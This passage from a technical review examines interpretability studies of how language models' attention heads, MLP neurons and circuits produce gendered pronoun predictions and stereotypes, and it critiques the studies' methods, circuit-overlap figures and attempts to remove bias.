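| Head | Technician first | Customer first | Change when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the technician's pronoun | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Copies the first pronoun | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Copies the latest pronoun | −1 | +1 | −2 |

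A perfect binding head has the same output in both versions, so transferring that output changes nothing and the head scores zero. A head that copies the first pronoun, which is the shortcut in RUFF, scores highest. A head that carried position, like those in the box circuit, could score negatively because it would direct later heads to the first sentence, which contains "she" in the customer-first version.

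Real heads are less clear-cut, and a binding head could score well if it happened to be more active in the technician-first version. The accuracy test does not settle whether the concept-level heads bind pronouns to people or copy the first pronoun, because "he" is both the first pronoun and the correct one in the texts the researchers used when they removed those heads. Repeating the removal with customer-first texts would help. Accuracy should fall if the heads bind pronouns to people, and hold steady or rise if they copy the first pronoun.

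A more basic problem with the token-level search is that, unless the published description reverses the two versions, it also selects heads that copy the first pronoun and penalises those that copy the latest. In the paper's example, the search transfers outputs from the customer-first version and rewards heads that favour "she", the first pronoun in that version.

Trinley and colleagues take the gains in accuracy as evidence that two copying routes compete, so that removing recency heads lets the model answer correctly. But in the customer-first text, the technician's "he" is both the latest pronoun and the correct one, so an improvement there cannot come from a switch between recency and binding.

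### Do stereotypes and stated pronouns share a route?

Trinley and colleagues conclude that stereotypes and stated pronouns affect the answer through the same concept-level heads. The head experiments do not test this, because they change the order of the sentences but not the occupation. Any stereotype information a head copies from "technician" is likely to be similar in both versions, so patching largely cancels it out. In the printed example, the stated pronoun is also the stereotypical one.

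The conclusion therefore depends on the binding and stereotype subspaces having similar scores. Those subspaces are in the residual stream at the prediction position, where the outputs of many heads add up, so two separate groups of heads could write to the same subspace, particularly if both write a pronoun. This doesn't fully explain the similar scores, because recency also supplies a pronoun and its subspace stays distinct.

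Even if the same heads are involved, patching or removing their whole outputs does not separate selection from copying. Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first "technician" can contain the stereotype but not the stated pronoun, which comes later. An earlier head could have copied "they" to the second "technician", however. A head that attends from the end of the prompt to the second "technician" could then copy both the stated pronoun and the stereotype.

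Alternatively, a single head might copy whichever pronoun it attends to. The stated pronoun could direct it to "they" in the introduction, and the stereotype could direct it to "he" in the list of options. The stereotype would then act by influencing which pronoun the head selects.

Patching only the values at the second "technician" would test the copying explanation, and patching only the queries at the end of the prompt would test the selection explanation. Researchers could also test whether the model's stereotypes depend on the concept-level heads by removing those heads while the model completes the task sentence without an introduction. If the model still preferred different pronouns for nurses and technicians, its stereotypes would not depend on those heads. Llama-8B and Gemma-9B would suit this test better than OLMo-1B, which already prefers "he" for almost every occupation.

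## Shared circuits for stereotype and word meaning, and attempts to remove bias

If the same heads lead a model from "nurse" to "she" and from "woman" to "she", switching them off to remove the stereotype would damage the model's ordinary English. The weight swaps by Vig and colleagues did not establish whether the same heads handle both. Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared the two cases directly in *GKnow*.

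### Prompts for both kinds of gender

GKnow is a dataset of 91,490 short prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. Each prompt contains one gender cue and is to be completed with another. The prompts cover 20 combinations of cue and answer, drawn from pronouns, statements of gender, names, lexically gendered nouns and stereotypically gendered terms. "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both lead to "she" and differ only in the noun. The stereotypical terms include 40 occupations as well as adjectives, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is?"

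For each of eight combinations, those that ask for a pronoun or a gender, they looked for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B and another in OLMo-7B. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which, like the method of Haklay and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching an edge. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (change in u's output between the two prompts) · (average gradient of the answer at v)

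A single gradient can be misleading when the model is nearly certain. If "she" already has almost all the probability, a tiny change at v barely affects the answer, although a complete swap to "he" would. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. Veloso and Schütze kept the highest-scoring edges, adding 10,000 at a time (less than 1% of the total in models of this size), until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance.

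### How much the circuits share

The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits, calculated as the number of shared components (nodes) or edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

| Circuits compared | Llama, nodes | Llama, edges | OLMo, nodes | OLMo, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun from a stereotypical noun; pronoun from a lexically gendered noun | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
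| Pronoun from a name; pronoun from a lexically gendered noun | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Pronoun from a stereotypical noun; gender from a stereotypical noun | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

If two circuits are the same size, an edge overlap of 0.46 means they share 63% of their edges. Two random circuits, each containing 7% of the model's edges, would overlap by only about 0.04. The node figures are less informative because Llama has only 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, so any circuit with tens of thousands of edges will include many of them.

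How much two circuits overlap depends more on the form of the answer than on whether the gender comes from a stereotype or from the word's meaning. In Llama, the circuit that gets "she" from "nurse" shares far more edges with the one that gets "she" from "sister" than with the circuit used to state the nurse's gender.

Veloso and Schütze also ran each circuit on the other circuits' prompts. In Llama, the stereotype circuit recovered 0.87 of the full model's performance on pronouns for lexically gendered nouns, and the lexical circuit recovered 0.88. On the stereotypical prompts, the lexical circuit recovered 0.75 and the stereotype circuit 0.89. In OLMo, the stereotype circuit recovered 0.98 on the lexical prompts, and the lexical circuit recovered 0.91 on the stereotypical ones. The stereotype may rely on the machinery for lexical gender plus some additional connections, but the stereotype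 circuit might also transfer better simply because it contains more edges.

The counterfactual prompts probably inflate these figures. In both kinds of prompt, Veloso and Schütze replaced the noun with a word of the opposite lexical gender, such as "man" for "nurse", so an edge can score highly in both circuits just by carrying the lexical gender of "man". The results are good evidence that the two kinds of gender share connections leading to the pronoun, but they probably overstate how much of the stereotype itself passes through those connections.

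It is also unclear how much of the shared circuitry consists of attention heads. Heads must outnumber MLP layers in circuits this large, but Veloso and Schütze report the balance between the two only layer by layer, for the edges common to all their tasks. In the middle layers, most of those edges involve heads in Llama, while most join MLP layers in OLMo. Veloso and Schütze also do not separate edges that feed selection from edges that feed copying.

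### Removing neurons and features

Veloso and Schütze then set to zero the 50 MLP neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped statements of gender. The stereotypical answer's share of the total probability of the stereotypical, opposite and neutral answers fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. On prompts where gender follows from a name, a pronoun or a noun's meaning, the correct answer's share also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Testing only on stereotypes would have shown the improvement but not this loss. Removing 50 random neurons changed almost nothing. Removing neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypes also had little effect, and the stereotypical share rose slightly, to 68.0%.

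Stereotype and word meaning may be easier to separate in units smaller than neurons or heads. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma-2-9B, removing selected features reduced stereotypes about gender and professions without lowering accuracy at recognising demographic groups from names. This result is compatible with GKnow, since names are a different test from words like "sister", and one neuron or head can carry several features. It suggests that stereotype and word meaning may be separable even when they share a head.

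### Fine-tuning the located heads

An earlier attempt to remove bias retrained heads instead of switching them off. Chintam and colleagues located heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs on the Professions prompts, then fine-tuned the model on about 25,800 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each version of the experiment, they let only certain components change.

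They measured bias as the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical version, where 0.5 means no overall preference. The original model scored 0.58 on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, a set of more and less stereotypical sentence pairs, 0.63 on WinoBias and 0.84 on Professions. The table shows the percentage improvement on each, averaged over five training runs, with an asterisk for p < 0.05. The last column shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text:

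| Components tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from causal mediation analysis | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* | 16.6 |
| Heads from ACDC | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* | 16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* | 17.5 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* | 12.6 |
| All attention layers | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6* | 19.1 |
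| Full model | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 | 44.2 |

The improvements are small in absolute terms, and the best result on CrowS-Pairs lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.55. The first two rows are identical in every column, although the overlaps Chintam and colleagues report imply that the two searches did not select exactly the same heads. One row may be a copying error, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

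Tuning a few heads harms the model less than tuning all of it, as Chintam and colleagues emphasise, but tuning the last four attention layers raised perplexity less than tuning any of the sets of ten heads.

### Wrong heads or unreliable measures

The located heads helped on CrowS-Pairs but not significantly on WinoBias, plausibly because a search based on pronoun prediction finds the wrong heads for coreference. The heads found on Professions differ from those that Vig and colleagues found on WinoBias, which seems to support this explanation.

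Chintam and colleagues, however, compared the probability of a whole WinoBias Type 2 sentence with each pronoun, for example "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient" and the same sentence with "her". The words before the pronoun are identical, so the comparison depends on how likely "him" and "her" are after "told", and on how likely the remaining words are after each pronoun. This is not a coreference test, because the model never has to identify who the pronoun refers to.

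WinoBias sentences mention two people, such as a physician and a secretary. When the pronoun refers to the physician, a head has to take gender information from the physician and not the secretary to predict the pronoun well. The Professions prompts mention only one person, so a search based on them can find heads that copy gender well without testing whether they select the right person. Those heads may therefore be insufficient for WinoBias.

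The table contains stronger evidence of a problem with the measures or the training. On WinoBias, the located heads did slightly worse than ten random ones. Tuning the last four attention layers improved the score by 4.2%, while tuning all the attention layers improved it by 0.1%. Neither result would be expected from a difference between prediction heads and coreference heads. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias also rank most of the interventions in nearly opposite orders.

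Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets capture implicit and explicit bias, which different components may represent. They also acknowledge wider doubts about whether current bias measures are valid. Because the scores are so inconsistent, the fine-tuning results neither establish nor rule out separate heads for coreference. A better test would locate heads using two-person sentences, fine-tune both sets of heads, and check which person the model links the pronoun to.

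### How stable are bias circuits?

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Bashir, Chandna and Sen, 2025) examined whether the edges behind a bias stay the same when the wording or the model's training changes. The study applied edge attribution patching, without the averaging step, to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama 2. The gender prompts put 320 professions into two templates, which for "doctor" read "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". The counterfactual replaced the profession with "broadcaster", which has no lexical gender, unlike "man", and for which the models' predictions were the most gender-neutral.

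Bashir and colleagues conclude that the important edges are unstable, but their evidence comes from nationality bias. "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" shared few important edges, whereas the two gender templates shared a substantial number. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare changed the important edges but not the bias, though they show this only for the nationality prompts. These results therefore don't show that gender circuits are equally unstable.

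The gender circuits may not represent occupational stereotypes. In one template, GPT-2 small favoured male words for 293 of the 320 professions, so a circuit for that behaviour could largely reflect a general preference for male words.

The highest-scoring edges for this male preference in GPT-2 small run from the word vectors to the first MLP layer, and to the key and query of head 0-5. An edge into a key or query affects which words the head attends to. The two prompts differ only at the profession, so before the first layer only the profession's own query has changed. Because of the causal mask, that query can direct attention only to the profession itself and the words before it. Head 0-5 is therefore helping to process the profession rather than determining which person to link to a pronoun.

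When Bashir and colleagues corrupted the most important edges, gender bias in GPT-2 small fell by about 20%, and performance on tests of grammar and named entities fell by less than 3%. In GPT-2 large, bias fell by only 1% to 3%, while the grammar score fell by 6% to 10%. Corrupting any large set of edges might hurt grammar this much, so without a comparison with random edges, the drop doesn't show that bias and grammar share specialized circuitry.

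In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a bias in which language models continue "we" more positively than "they". In Llama 3 8B, patching the top 1% of edges reduced the bias score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for random edges. Both interventions also harmed general language performance, so the harm alone is weak evidence that the bias and general language ability share a circuit.

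Prama and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, about 90% of the top 300 edges in GPT-2 small stayed the same, but in Llama 2 only 2% of the top 300 for positive statements about "we" did. Their method follows information into a head only through its values, so it would miss a change in which tokens the head attends to.

### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model must predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

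Circuits from separate samples of equally common words overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by just 0.01 to 0.03 less. Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges found in only one frequency group's circuit and added them to the edges common to all groups. The added edges helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own group. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms on a task with two deliberately different rules.

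These results make the edge overlap of 0.46 in GKnow hard to interpret. In the four larger Pythia models, circuits found by repeated searches for a single task overlapped by 0.39 to 0.59. The comparison is rough because the search methods and models differ, but the unshared edges in Llama may not be specific to either kind of gender. Extracting the lexical circuit several times from different nouns would give the right baseline. The cross-tests of performance are better evidence, because two circuits can perform the same task with different edges.

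The copying study also gives a reason for caution about named heads. Between 75% and 93% of the edges specific to one frequency group involved attention, but only 1% to 2% of the group-specific edges reappeared in every repeated search. By contrast, 85% to 100% of the well-known mechanism for copying sequences was common to all groups. A head that appears in a single search, such as the four that only DiffMask+ selected, may therefore be one of several interchangeable heads. The evidence is stronger for heads 9-7 and 10-9 in GPT-2 small because two different methods identified them, but it covers only predicting pronouns from names.

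### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often check that they have found the right component by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject's vectors, restored the MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They then edited an MLP layer to make the model state a false answer.

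How strongly a layer appeared to store a fact barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the component was necessary, that it was the best place to intervene, or that editing elsewhere would have failed.

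That study covered facts and MLP layers, but Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They edited 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B to make its answers more truthful. With a simple edit, heads that a probe had linked to truthfulness worked much better than random heads. When they optimised the edits, random heads often worked as well as the probe-selected ones, and both came close to the result of tuning all the attention layers. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched that result.

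An invented example with the push formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", three heads push toward "she" by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, a total of 2.0. Training a fourth head, which previously contributed nothing, to push by −2.0 would remove the preference. The model would look unbiased on this prompt, but the three original heads would still copy the stereotype. If the fourth head wrote the same vector after "The woman said that", it would also weaken the correct preference for "she".

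Chintam and colleagues found that training the heads they had located reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, while training a random set of heads did not. This is some evidence that the located heads were better places to intervene with that training method, though it rests on one random set and does not extend to WinoBias. It doesn't show that the stereotype originates in those heads, because they may pass on an association that earlier layers had already added at the noun.

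The same caution applies to edits that change only which tokens a head attends to. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran reduced bias on ambiguous prompts that compare two entities by scaling attention in selected layers (*Attention Speaks Volumes*). Reducing attention to "nurse" also weakens a stereotype that lies entirely in what a head copies from that word, so a drop in bias after such an edit shows that attention can control the bias, not that the bias entered through attention.
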